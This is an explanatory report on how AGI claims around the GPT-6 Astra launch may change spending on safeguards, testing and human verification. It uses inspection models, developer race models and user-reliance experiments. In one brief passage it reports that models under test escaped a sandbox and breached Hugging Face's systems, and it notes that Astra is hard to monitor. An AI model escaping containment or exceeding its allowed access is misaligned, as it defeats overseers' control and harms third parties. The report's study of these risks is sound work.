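# How claims about AGI affect spending on AI safeguards, testing and verification

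## What is capability framing, and which safety decisions could it change?

Capability framing is the way people describe what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do. A company can present the same language model as a writing aid, as an agent that does a professional's work, or as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. The choice of description may change what people expect of the model without changing its abilities. Organisations act on such expectations when they decide how long to test a system, what limits to put on it and how closely to check its work.

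Two kinds of organisation make these decisions. Developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train AI models. Deployers use models in their own products or operations, such as a bank that uses one to answer customers or a hospital that uses one to draft discharge letters. Both must choose safeguards, which are anything that prevents or limits harm from a system, including filters, access limits, monitoring and human approval. A description of a model's abilities, accurate or not, might raise spending on safeguards, lower it or leave it unchanged. For example, a firm may drop checks it still needs after hearing a true claim that a model is very capable, or take useful precautions because a false claim frightened it.

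### Claims, measurements and forecasts

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and within a day people had described it in three different ways. One was a capability claim, a statement that a system can do something, whether or not anyone has tested it. Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached AGI. Brockman also offered a forecast, that people might eventually see Astra as the arrival of AGI. Nobody can check that yet, because it depends on how people judge Astra in the future.

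The third description was of measured capability, which is what a system achieves in a stated test under stated conditions. ARC Prize, an organisation that builds reasoning tests, ran Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, which differed because of the harness, the software around a model that controls what information it keeps and which tools it can use. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning between turns and compresses long conversations. With reasoning effort set to "low", the gap was much wider, at 17.5% against 98.0%.

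A deployer therefore cannot treat a score as a fixed property of the model, because the deployer's own software may resemble either harness or neither. People also frame a measurement when they report it. ARC Prize called the results a major milestone and said in the same post that it was not claiming Astra was AGI. A trade publication reported the same two numbers under the headline *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (The Next Web, 2026).

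### Definitions of AGI

AGI has no agreed definition. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) traces the disagreement to the word "intelligence", which people use both to describe a behaviour and to approve of it, so every definition includes a choice about which abilities matter. Definitions differ, for example, on whether physical work counts. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed a test in which a machine enters an average American home and makes coffee, while Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" framework leaves out physical tasks. A model with no body would therefore fail Wozniak's test even if it scored highly on DeepMind's scale.

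OpenAI's charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It does not specify which tasks count or how much is "most".

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a cognitive standard, the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper starts from a theory that divides human intelligence into broad abilities, such as reasoning and memory. It adapts psychologists' tests for each ability and combines the results into a score on which 100% means AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, with long-term memory among GPT-5's worst deficits.

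ARC Prize focuses on learning, and defines an AGI as a system that could learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person. Astra did very well on the games by this standard. With the more generous harness and maximum effort, it needed fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize still did not call it AGI, because the games, unlike much of the world, have fixed rules and definite endings.

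A broader economic definition is based on AI's effects. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, describes "transformative AI" as AI that changes society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Forecasters often take this to mean a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. No model could meet that standard on the day of its release, whatever its abilities, because the economy would not have had time to respond.

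One system can thus meet some definitions of AGI and fail others. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim passed under a definition that counts task performance, but failed under the psychometric and skill-learning definitions. It could not be judged under the economic definition without evidence that AI was replacing labour. Aguilera Briones was the only scorer and used sources from 2024 and 2025, and Astra's results have since weakened the case that current systems fail on skill learning. The economic standard still looks demanding. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and a later version of Astra, real tasks from the research institute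 Epoch AI. None met the institute's standard for an employee. Tasks from one small employer cover far less than "most economically valuable work", but the results show how a model can beat people at learning new games and still fall short in a job.

Strong claims about AI can have substance despite these failures. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that the model completes half the time. Its original results showed this length doubling every four months. An update in November 2026 added much longer tasks and found some abilities still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), adds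 that these abilities are getting harder to measure. Models' judgement lags behind these abilities. Newsroom America reported that METR's staff found none of the evaluations models designed for them to be useful. METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step up on tasks with checkable answers. It thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research, but was unsure. A person who says in late 2026 that a model does expert work may therefore well be right about some kinds of work, but the effect of saying so is a separate question.

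### How definitions have moved judgements

Wording changes experts' forecasts. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers' median forecast for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. For the full automation of labour, which sounds similar, the median was 2116, 69 years later. Even when the definition stayed the same, rephrasing the question moved the answers by ten to fifteen years.

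Capability framing can also change policy advice. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a RAND wargame in which participants advised a fictional US president. Players first learned that China's Communist Party had begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within twelve months. Then a leading American company asked for government support, saying it had crossed a performance threshold that amounted to AGI, and the players had to judge whether to believe it. Their recommendations depended on how much time they thought the government had, which in turn depended on how each of them defined AGI. Players who expected a decisive advantage for whoever reached AGI first wanted an aggressive response that would bypass the government's usual procedures. Others put more weight on safety and were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with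 China.

This is suggestive evidence that framing has an effect, but it has a clear weakness because the players brought their own definitions. Someone who already feared losing to China may have preferred a definition that made AGI sound close and decisive, so that fear could explain both the definition and the advice. The exercises in the series are also short. Girven, who works on them at RAND, describes two-hour tabletop sessions. And the players were choosing national policy, which is quite different from setting a company's testing budget.

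### The decisions at stake

For a developer, the main decisions that a belief about capability could alter are:

- how long to test a model before release, and whether to bring in outside evaluators
- whom to give access, and to which functions
- how closely to monitor the model's reasoning and actions once people are using it
- how many staff and how much computing power to assign to safety work

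The Astra launch involved several of these. OpenAI slowed the release to add safety testing, started with a limited set of organisations, and kept the strongest cybersecurity functions for a small group of trusted testers. It also acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than it wanted and called better monitoring a research priority, which commits staff and computing power to the problem.

A deployer has a different list:

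- which acceptance tests a system must pass before it joins a workflow
- which outputs a person reviews, and how thoroughly
- what permissions the system holds, such as sending email, changing records or spending money
- what fallback exists if the system fails or the supplier withdraws it

Hong's trial at Epoch AI resembles an acceptance test because it used the institute's real work and the standard it sets for its own staff, rather than the tasks and standard of a general benchmark. Deployers rarely know as much as developers about how a model was made, so they may rely more on what the supplier tells them.

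Engineers distinguish verification, which means checking whether a system or one of its outputs meets a stated requirement, from validation, which means checking whether the system suits its actual use. Suppose a hospital buys a model to summarise patient records, and the specification says each summary must list every current medicine. Staff can verify this by comparing summaries with records. The summaries may pass every time and still be unsafe, because doctors on the night shift also need to know which medicines a patient stopped taking last week, and the specification doesn't require that. Only validation, with doctors using the summaries in their work, would reveal the omission. The word "general" could plausibly do more harm to validation than to verification, since it suggests that the system already suits any use, including the buyer's.

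All of these checks take money or time. Whether a stronger claim should lead an organisation to use more or fewer of them depends on how frequent and how damaging it expects errors to be. Economists can express this decision as a model of inspection.

### Why the effect of framing is hard to isolate

Talk of AGI tends to increase when other things are changing too, as happened with Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) put the model at the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, the company's first to reach it, and gave that as the reason for stronger protections. Anthropic, Meta and Google announced updates to their own models in the same week, as Fried notes, so there was pressure to ship. In July OpenAI had disclosed that models under test had escaped a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. An incident like that gives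 any company a reason to test more, as does a new law, however the company describes its product.

OpenAI slowed the release after it determined that Astra might reach the Critical level. Brockman made the AGI claim later, at the launch, so the public claim cannot have caused the delay, though a private belief that AGI was near could have contributed. The contract between OpenAI and Microsoft once gave AGI a formal meaning, but when reporters asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger (quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). So if the word now changes what OpenAI spends on safety, it presumably does so through what people inside and outside the company believe.

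A little notation makes the problem exact. Let S(c, x, d) stand for the effort an organisation puts into safeguards when a system has capability c, outside conditions such as competition, incidents and law are x, and the system carries description d. A comparison of spending before and after an AGI announcement gives

S(c₁, x₁, d₁) − S(c₀, x₀, d₀),

where all three terms have changed. The effect of framing is

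S(c₁, x₁, d₁) − S(c₁, x₁, d₀),

the difference that the new description makes when the system and its circumstances stay as they are. Nobody observes the last term, because the organisation did not live through the same month with the same model under a plainer name.

An experiment can test whether the way a system is described changes how carefully people check its outputs. Researchers take one system, or one fixed set of its outputs with known errors, and randomly assign people to read different descriptions of the system. One group reads that it approaches human-level general intelligence, and the other reads that it is a program for drafting text. The researchers then record how many outputs each group opens, how long people spend on them and how many errors they catch. These records are better evidence than people's answers about what they would do, because people can say they would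 check carefully and then not do it.

Such an experiment also has to account for the information that a description carries. A buyer who knows nothing else about a model can reasonably expect more from one that its maker calls AGI. The experiment therefore needs to show both groups the same test results to find out whether the wording has any further effect. Publishing better measurements would correct a buyer who lacks facts, but might not help one who has read the scores and is still less cautious because the model is called "general".

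Evidence about whole organisations will be weaker, because researchers cannot randomly assign descriptions of AI systems to boards such as OpenAI's. The closest substitutes are experiments in which purchasing or safety managers set a budget for a fictional system, and cases where a supplier renames a product without changing it and customers' records of checking the product survive from before and after the renaming.

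## Why might a claim of general intelligence raise or lower spending on checks?

A claim that a system is generally intelligent can lead a firm to expect fewer mistakes, which weakens the case for checking. The firm may also expect each mistake to do more damage, which is a reason to check more. A simple model of inspection shows how these effects combine.

### A model of inspection

Suppose a firm uses an AI system for many similar tasks and can pay a person to check each output. Let

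- e be the share of outputs that the firm believes contain an error
- d be the chance that a check catches an error
- L be the loss from each error that gets through
- c be the cost of one check.

A check saves e × d × L on average, so it pays when

e × d × L > c.

Suppose a firm pays $2 to check each task an AI system completes. A check catches 80% of errors, and each missed error costs the firm $500. Checking saves money if the error rate is above 2 / (0.8 × 500), or 0.5%. If the true rate is 2%, each check prevents an average of $8 in losses, for a net benefit of $6. The supplier then announces that the system has reached AGI, and the firm's manager lowers the estimated error rate to 0.2%. At that rate, a check would prevent only 80 cents in losses, so the manager stops checking. The true error rate is still 2%, so the firm is now $6 worse off per task on average.

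If the claim were accurate and the error rate had fallen to 0.2%, stopping the checks would be the right decision and would save $1.20 a task. To show that a capability claim did harm, someone therefore has to measure the error rate as well as the drop in checking that followed.

The same claim might persuade the firm to give the system wider powers. For example, a system that used to draft refunds for a clerk to approve might now issue them and change customers' accounts, which raises L to $5,000. Even at a believed error rate of 0.2%, a check now appears to save $8, so the manager keeps checking. The tenfold rise in L has cancelled out the tenfold fall in e. Whether a claim reduces checking depends on whether it lowers e by a larger factor than it raises L, and a claim may change both if the firm takes "general intelligence" as a reason to delegate more.

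*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies similar reasoning to a very large L, the loss of human life. It estimates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than annual GDP per capita. If the danger falls within the next two decades, that could justify spending 5% of GDP a year on reducing it, depending on how well the spending works (the counterpart of d). Most of the paper's scenarios justify spending at least 1% of GDP a year, even when future generations are given no weight. Someone who accepts such estimates and hears that AGI is near could want far more spent on safeguards, even while thinking that the system rarely errs.

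A claim of general intelligence could also lower d, because a reviewer who thinks the system knows better may read less closely. Experiments can measure this effect. If d fell from 0.8 to 0.2 in the original example, a check would save exactly the $2 it costs, so the firm would gain nothing from checking, even though its accounts would show the same spending on checks as before.

### Errors that spread, and losses that fall on someone else

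The model treats every task as separate, but AI agents often work in chains, where each step uses the output of the one before. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) derives a similar rule for such chains: a stricter check is worth using when its extra cost is no more than the loss it prevents. Checks in the paper's model catch only errors inherited from earlier steps, so even a perfect check is of limited use if most errors are new. If each step adds a new error 2% of the time and checks catch 80% of inherited ones, the long-run share of corrupted outputs is about 2.5% by the paper's formula. With no checks, the share approaches 100%, because nothing else in the model removes errors. Real chains are finite and some mistakes don't matter, but a manager who judges a chain by the error rate of one step will still underestimate what checking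 is worth.

The simple model also assumes that whoever decides on checks bears the loss. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) drops this assumption. In its model, a worker chooses whether to hand a task to an AI and how much effort to put into checking the result, and redoes the task after finding an error. The employer loses more from a failure than the worker does. The worker does best by delegating everything or nothing, so a small change in belief can make the worker switch abruptly from doing the work to passing on unchecked output.

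In the paper's main example, the AI succeeds at 65% of tasks and the worker at 75%. When workers believe the AI succeeds at 70%, more of them delegate in ways that harm the employer. The formulas imply that a worker must then be about a sixth better at detecting errors before any checking seems worth the effort. The switch to delegating is abrupt partly because the example leaves out any drawback that rises steeply with the amount delegated. When Huang and colleagues add one, some workers delegate only part of their work and the switch becomes gradual.

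Huang and colleagues illustrate the model with a clinician who diagnosed 38 cases with and without AI. The clinician fully matched the experts' labels on 44.7% of cases without AI and 39.5% with it, while the AI alone matched them on 36.8%. Using AI also cut the clinician's time by about a third. This is the model's trade-off, in which the worker saves time and the hospital loses accuracy, but the loss here was only two cases and could easily be chance.

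Firms can also check some outputs and skip others. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) measured the cost of checking the work of AI software agents as they run. Checking every step multiplied the total cost by 3.0 to 3.9 when the agent's own model did the checking, and by 2.1 to 2.3 when a small separate model did. Checks can recover part of their cost by stopping an agent from following a wrong path. With checks at 15% of steps, the work had to become 22% shorter to cover the cost of self-checking, or 10% shorter if the checker added no usage fees. The largest reductions observed were 17% and 19%, which would cover the checker without usage fees but not self-checking. These figures include only the cost of running the agents. A firm that loses $500 on a bug could reasonably pay for checks that never recover their computing cost.

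### Waiting for a better model

A forecast that AGI is close affects spending differently from a claim about the present system. A manager who believes the forecast may accept that the current system needs checks, but put off building them because the next system might not need them.

Suppose the firm in the example handles 1,000 tasks a month, so that checking brings a net benefit of $6,000 a month, but it must first spend $30,000 on test cases, record-keeping and training for reviewers. The firm would recover that outlay in five months. If a new model arrives in three months and makes the checks useless, they will have saved only $18,000, so it is rational to wait. If the model takes a year, the checks will save $72,000 and waiting is a mistake. If the two dates are equally likely, the expected saving is $45,000, which exceeds the outlay, so the firm should build the checks now.

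This calculation often overstates the case for waiting, because it assumes the new model makes the checks worthless. Test cases and records of past errors usually remain useful, and the firm needs them to find out whether the new model really has an error rate of 0.2%. Release dates can also slip. A firm that decides every quarter to wait three more months will have lost $72,000 after a year to avoid spending $30,000. Averages are also a poor guide if one error could bankrupt the firm or kill someone.

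The firm could instead postpone using the system. Errors cost it an average of $10 a task without checks. Checking costs $2 a task and reduces the average cost of errors to $2, for a total of $4. A task that earns between $4 and $10 is therefore worth giving to the system only if the firm checks the output. A firm that wants to wait for better checks should leave such tasks to people until then.

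Reviewers also lose their skill if they stop reviewing. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models expertise as a stock that grows with practice and decays without it. In the paper's formula, the cost of checking is inversely proportional to expertise, so halving expertise at a fixed wage doubles the cost. In the example, the cost of a check, c, would rise to $4 and the break-even error rate would rise from 0.5% to 1%. A firm that stopped checking because it expected a better model could then find checking too expensive to resume if the model fell short.

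Rivals are another reason not to wait. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states that can deploy a risky technology before they have learned how to reduce its dangers. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the state that is behind is not very capable, that state holds back from early deployment unless it catches up with the leader. Researchers use models of races to study how greater hostility changes this decision.

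### Races between developers

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. The race has five steps:

1. Chance gives each team a capability between 0 and µ. A large µ means that ability matters much more than cutting corners.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
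3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins.
4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
5. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − h if a rival's AI succeeds.

The number h measures "enmity" between teams. At h = 0, a team does not care who wins, and at h = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own.

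Consider first n teams that know nobody's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × h, so the gain is εsh/µ. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster, which costs ε/n. The two balance at

s = µ / (hn),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With two teams, full enmity and µ = 2, both teams choose complete safety and the risk of disaster is zero. With five teams, safety falls to 0.4 and the risk is 60%.

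Now suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the leader is ahead by a gap Δ. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the runner-up must set its own safety just below s − Δ. Its payoff is then about s − Δ, compared with s(1 − h) if it lets the leader win, where h is the level of enmity. The highest safety level at which the leader still wins is therefore Δ/h. With full enmity (h = 1), a leader ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3 and has a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

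For two teams with h = 1 and µ = 2, the overall risk is 0% if nobody knows any capability, 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if all capabilities are public. Teams that know nothing are already completely safe, so learning that the gap is wide can't make them safer. Information increases the risk because teams that learn the race is close have a reason to cut corners.

The pattern does not hold at h = 0.5 and µ = 0.5, where the same formulas give a lower risk for public knowledge (67%) than for private knowledge (78%), though ignorance is still safest (50%). A later paper, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, finds that when capabilities are revealed, states compete less if they discover they are far apart and harder if they discover they are close. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) summarises the research as showing that public knowledge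 reduces risk, except when rivalry is intense and cutting corners almost guarantees victory. By this reasoning, the effect of an AGI announcement on other developers depends on how far behind it shows them to be.

Rivals may also infer a laboratory's progress from its safety warnings. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) models a laboratory that finds a hazard in its own system and decides whether to report it, and a competitor that then decides whether to speed up. Hazards turn up more often in advanced projects, so a warning is also a sign of progress. Suppose that one project in five has a hazard, and that 80% of projects with a hazard are advanced, compared with 30% of those without. A rival with no other information puts the chance that the laboratory is advanced at 40%, and a warning raises it to 80%. The rival speeds up if the extra value of moving early outweighs the extra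 risk it has just learned about. In some versions of the model, fear of this response keeps every laboratory silent. OpenAI's statement that Astra had reached its "Critical" level was a warning that also signalled progress.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that one team takes the whole prize, that each team chooses its level of safety once, and that safety only ever slows a team down. In the present market, several developers sell models at the same time and earn money during the race, and some customers pay for reliability. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested repeated choices in a game that lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Players who fell behind developed less safely. This fits poorly with the idea that a visible gap makes a race safer, although being slightly behind may affect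 players differently from being hopelessly behind.

### Short and long races

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which teams compete over many rounds for a share of the market in each round and a large prize at the end. Teams that skip precautions save money and move faster, but risk a setback that wipes out their winnings. Teams tend to copy whichever strategy earns more.

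Suppose cutting corners makes a team 1.5 times as fast, and the prize far outweighs any other payoff. Two safe teams share the prize. Two unsafe teams share it 1.5 times as quickly, but each keeps its winnings only if it avoids a setback. Both do better by being safe if the risk of a setback is above 1 − 1/1.5, or 33%. However, an unsafe team that faces a safe one takes the entire prize. In Han and colleagues' model, this temptation means that safe behaviour spreads only when the risk is above 1 − 1/(3 × 1.5), or 78%. Between 33% and 78%, corner-cutting spreads even though every team would be better off if all were safe.

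The longer the race, the less the prize is worth per round. In the paper's example, the prize is 10,000 and the market is worth 4 a round. The prize adds 100 a round over 100 rounds, but only 0.01 a round over a million. At a 60% risk of a setback, unsafe teams dominate the short race and safe teams dominate the long one. A convincing forecast that AGI is near could therefore make developers less careful even if the technology and its dangers stayed the same. Han and colleagues write that rhetoric about how close AGI is "might strongly influence" the race, but they leave this effect out of their model.

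In long races where the risk of a setback is low, teams may instead be more cautious than is good for society, and Han and colleagues find that looser monitoring would then increase the total benefit. The thresholds assume many teams that copy one another. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) describes them as results for "well-mixed" populations, in which any team may meet any other. Only a few companies build frontier models, and each has its own investors, staff and written policies, so the direction of the effect is more believable than the exact percentages.

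### When checking costs more than doing the work

Catalini and colleagues argue that the cost of doing work with AI is falling much faster than the cost of verifying it. In their model, the cost of automating a task is its difficulty divided by the available computing power and knowledge. The cost of verifying it is an expert's wage, multiplied by the time it takes for mistakes to show and divided by the expert's experience. A compiler finds some software errors in milliseconds, while it can take years to learn that a venture capital investment was bad. More computing power lowers the cost of automation but not the cost of verification.

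A firm automates a task if AI is cheaper than a worker's wage, and can afford to verify it if the cost fits its verification budget. This produces four zones:

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Hard to automate** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

As automation gets cheaper, more tasks enter the runaway risk zone. Firms use AI there anyway because they keep the savings while other people bear part of the harm. If the firm in the inspection model bore only a tenth of each $500 loss, its break-even error rate would rise from 0.5% to 5%, and it would stop checking a system that makes errors 2% of the time. Catalini and colleagues therefore favour strict liability and compulsory insurance, which would make the firm count the full loss.

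There is good evidence that verifying content can cost more than generating it. In *VEX-Bench* (2026), the cheapest models produced a false news article for about 0.1 cents, while checking it with an AI fact-checker cost over 20 cents, mostly for web searches. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) points out that a scientist constructs an argument once, while each reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct it.

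But some answers are easier to check than to find. Catalini and colleagues give mathematical proofs and protein structures as examples. In one task in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), models had to find the stretch of a genetic sequence that could code for a protein. They almost never produced a correct answer, but several could tell valid candidates from invalid ones. The gap between doing and verifying therefore varies by task, and a general claim about AI is little help in estimating it.

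The inspection rule does not include the cost of producing an output. A $2 check that saves $8 is worth buying whether the output cost $50 or a tenth of a cent. Cheap output causes trouble because there is so much of it. If a firm's reviewers can check 200 outputs a day and the system produces 20,000, they can check only 1% and have to choose those with the highest expected loss. *NOVA* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about AI used for discovery: when verification costs far more than generation, the capacity to verify limits how fast discovery can proceed. It adds that no single division of resources between the two is best in every setting.

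Firms can also use AI to check AI, which Catalini and colleagues consider dangerous because similar models may share blind spots. They assume the penalty for shared errors is large but do not estimate it. Suppose an AI checker costs 5 cents a task and catches 40% of errors. In the running example, it saves $4 a task and lowers the error rate to 1.2%. If a person catches 80% of the remaining errors, a human check saves another $4.80 and costs $2, so the firm should use both. But if the firm accepts a false claim that the AI checker catches 95% of errors, the human check appears to save only 40 cents, and the firm drops it.

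Catalini and colleagues call the debate over whether AI counts as AGI a distraction. They argue that human and machine intelligence are specialised for such different things that the exact point of parity hardly matters. In their economic model, firms decide what to check based on costs, regardless of what the system is called. If checking falls after an AGI announcement, the cause may therefore be a change in costs rather than the announcement itself, since the new system may also have made output cheaper and more plentiful.

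### Predictions

The models lead to predictions that evidence could confirm or refute:

- When two groups see the same test results and face the same stakes, the group that reads the stronger description checks less, especially on tasks where checking only just pays. If both groups check equally, the wording itself has no effect.
- Firms that give a system wider powers after a capability claim keep their checks or add to them. Firms that widen its powers and cut checks together are either underestimating the possible loss or leaving it to others.
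- Firms that expect a better model within months postpone expensive checks that suit only the current one, and keep building test cases they can reuse. Postponing both would suggest that the forecast has become an excuse.
- An announcement that reveals a close race leads rivals to shorten their safety testing, and one that reveals a wide lead does not. Longer testing after news of a close race would count against the race models.
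- Checking falls most where mistakes take a long time to show and the deployer bears little of the loss, whatever the supplier calls the system. If it falls mainly after claims of AGI, with costs unchanged, the description matters more than Catalini and colleagues allow.

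## Do people check an AI less when it is described as more capable?

Experiments give some evidence that people agree more with an AI after reading an impressive description of it. Whether they also check it less is mostly unknown, because few researchers have measured checking. Studies of how people respond to AI usually record one or more of three things:

- trust, which is what people say about a system's reliability or their willingness to depend on it
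- agreement, which is how often, or how closely, people's answers match the system's
- checking, which is what people do to find out whether an output is right, such as opening its sources, searching for other evidence or spending longer on it.

How often people agree with an AI and how much they say they trust it don't reliably show how much they check it. A person can agree with an output after checking it thoroughly or without reading it, and someone who reports little trust may still accept every answer because checking is tedious. More agreement is overreliance only if people accept wrong outputs that a check would have exposed.

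### An impressive description can raise agreement

*User Judgment of an AI Model is Biased by its Description* (Chu, Karcz and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest effect, from a small experiment with 42 students on computer science courses. Each student did a practice job interview by video and, a few days later, viewed online scores for how concise and how anxious their answers had been. The students believed an AI had produced the scores, but trained researchers had scored the answers by hand.

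Half the students read that a graduate student had built the model using a decision tree (a simple method) and 150 interview transcripts. The other half read that Meta had built it using a neural network trained on 63 million news articles. A label also described the model's complexity as "Basic" or "Advanced". Everyone had to pass a quiz on the description before continuing.

The students rated six of their own answers before they read the description of the system, then rated them again when they saw its scores. Those who thought the system was advanced moved their ratings further towards its scores, with an effect size of r = 0.44 (by convention, 0.3 is medium and 0.5 is large). Their ratings were also closer to the system's across all 12 answers they reviewed (r = 0.42). They agreed more with its written advice (r = 0.33) and were more willing to apply it (r = 0.31). Reported trust did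 not differ significantly between the groups.

Chu and colleagues tested six outcomes, which raises the odds that one will look significant by chance. A strict correction for this requires a p-value below about 0.008. The two results about ratings meet that threshold, but the two about advice do not.

The descriptions differed in the developer, the method and the training data, so we can't tell which mattered. A student could also reasonably expect more from Meta than from one graduate student. The scores were fairly good and had no planted errors, so a student who moved towards them was not necessarily making a mistake. The experiment shows that a description can change how much people defer to identical output, but it did not measure whether they examined that output less.

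### Beliefs about a model can change without changing reliance

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with American adults. In the first, 470 people either saw no video or watched one of three, each under five minutes long, that presented language models as machines, as tools or as companions. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how far such models have each of 40 mental capacities.

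The companion video raised the average rating to 2.76, compared with 2.40 in the other groups. For cognitive capacities, such as reasoning and remembering, the average was 5.00 in the companion group and 4.47 in the others. Of these experiments, this one came closest to persuading people that a system is more intelligent in general, but the companion video did not make them trust the system more. Trust in the models' outputs was highest after the tool video (4.77) and significantly lower after the companion video (4.31).

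The second experiment, with 604 new participants, tested how much people relied on an AI. After watching the same videos, participants answered eight difficult factual questions with the help of a fictional model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. For example, one answer said that people could scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, and then that diving was banned there.

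The companion video again changed beliefs about the model's mind, but the videos had no significant overall effect on reliance. People gave the same answer as Theta 76.6% of the time after the companion video, 74.4% after the tool video, 75.1% after the machine video and 75.8% after no video. The margins of error are about five points either way, so the videos may have had a small effect, but probably not a large one.

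The groups did differ in one respect. All agreed less often with answers that contradicted themselves, but the drop was largest among people who had watched the machine video. They agreed with 87% of consistent answers and 57% of contradictory ones, compared with 85% and 62% for all participants. A plain account of how a model works may therefore make people read more critically. This gives some support to the idea that a grander account would make them read less critically, but the support is weak because people who watched the companion video were no less sceptical than people who saw no video.

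People can notice a contradiction just by reading carefully. When they could not see a problem on the page, they agreed with 80% of Theta's wrong answers and 71% of its right ones, a difference that was not statistically reliable. They would have needed outside evidence to find those errors.

### Descriptions that made little difference

In a larger study, *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) tested whether people prefer products described as if they were human. They asked 954 people, mostly from South Africa and the UK, to choose between pairs of fictitious products such as legal advisers, drones and shopping assistants. In each pair, one description used human terms, such as "knows" or "decides", and the other avoided them. The researchers chose at random which product was described in human terms.

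When asked which product they would trust for themselves, people chose the one with the human description 2,544 times (51%) and the other 2,441 times (49%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The result was almost the same when they were asked which product would give users better output.

Some types of product were exceptions. People favoured human terms for recommendation systems and personal assistants. They favoured plain terms for drones in the first of the study's two rounds, but not in the second, when Inie and colleagues used a different kind of human language for drones. With so many comparisons, a few of these exceptions are probably due to chance.

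Participants' comments suggest one reason why plain language does not reliably lower trust. Some people did not realise that the plainly described products were AI. One seemed to trust a product that used "automatic pattern matching" more than "any AI", although both terms described the same technology. So a company that drops the term "AI" to sound modest might reassure customers who dislike AI. However, the choices were hypothetical, and nobody used a product or had any output to check.

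Placebo studies test the effect of expecting an AI's help when there is no AI. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) reports two online experiments in which people solved word puzzles. Some read that an AI would analyse their webcam image and choose puzzles to suit them, while others expected no such help. The description raised people's expectations in the first experiment and their ratings of their own performance in the second. It had no significant effect on their error rate in either experiment.

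Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do*, tried to lower people's expectations of an AI as well as raise them. They asked 64 people to identify letters that flashed on a screen, and said that an AI would adjust the pace of the task to each person's stress, though no AI was used. One group read that the system was reliable and improved performance. The other read that it was unreliable and risky, and had made earlier users perform worse.

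Both groups expected to do better with the AI switched on. On average, people estimated that they would get (or had got) 142 of 200 letters right with the AI and 130 without it. The description of the AI made no detectable difference to these estimates. Their actual accuracy was very slightly higher when they believed the AI was on, at 90.1% compared with 89.4%.

Inattention explains part of this. In a follow-up, all 90 participants read the negative description. Those who could continue without understanding it expected about 20 more correct answers with the AI than without. Those who first had to answer questions about it correctly expected only about three more, which was indistinguishable from no benefit. But they still expected to be faster and do better overall with the AI. A warning that a system is unreliable may therefore have little effect unless people have to show they understood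 it, and even then it may not be enough.

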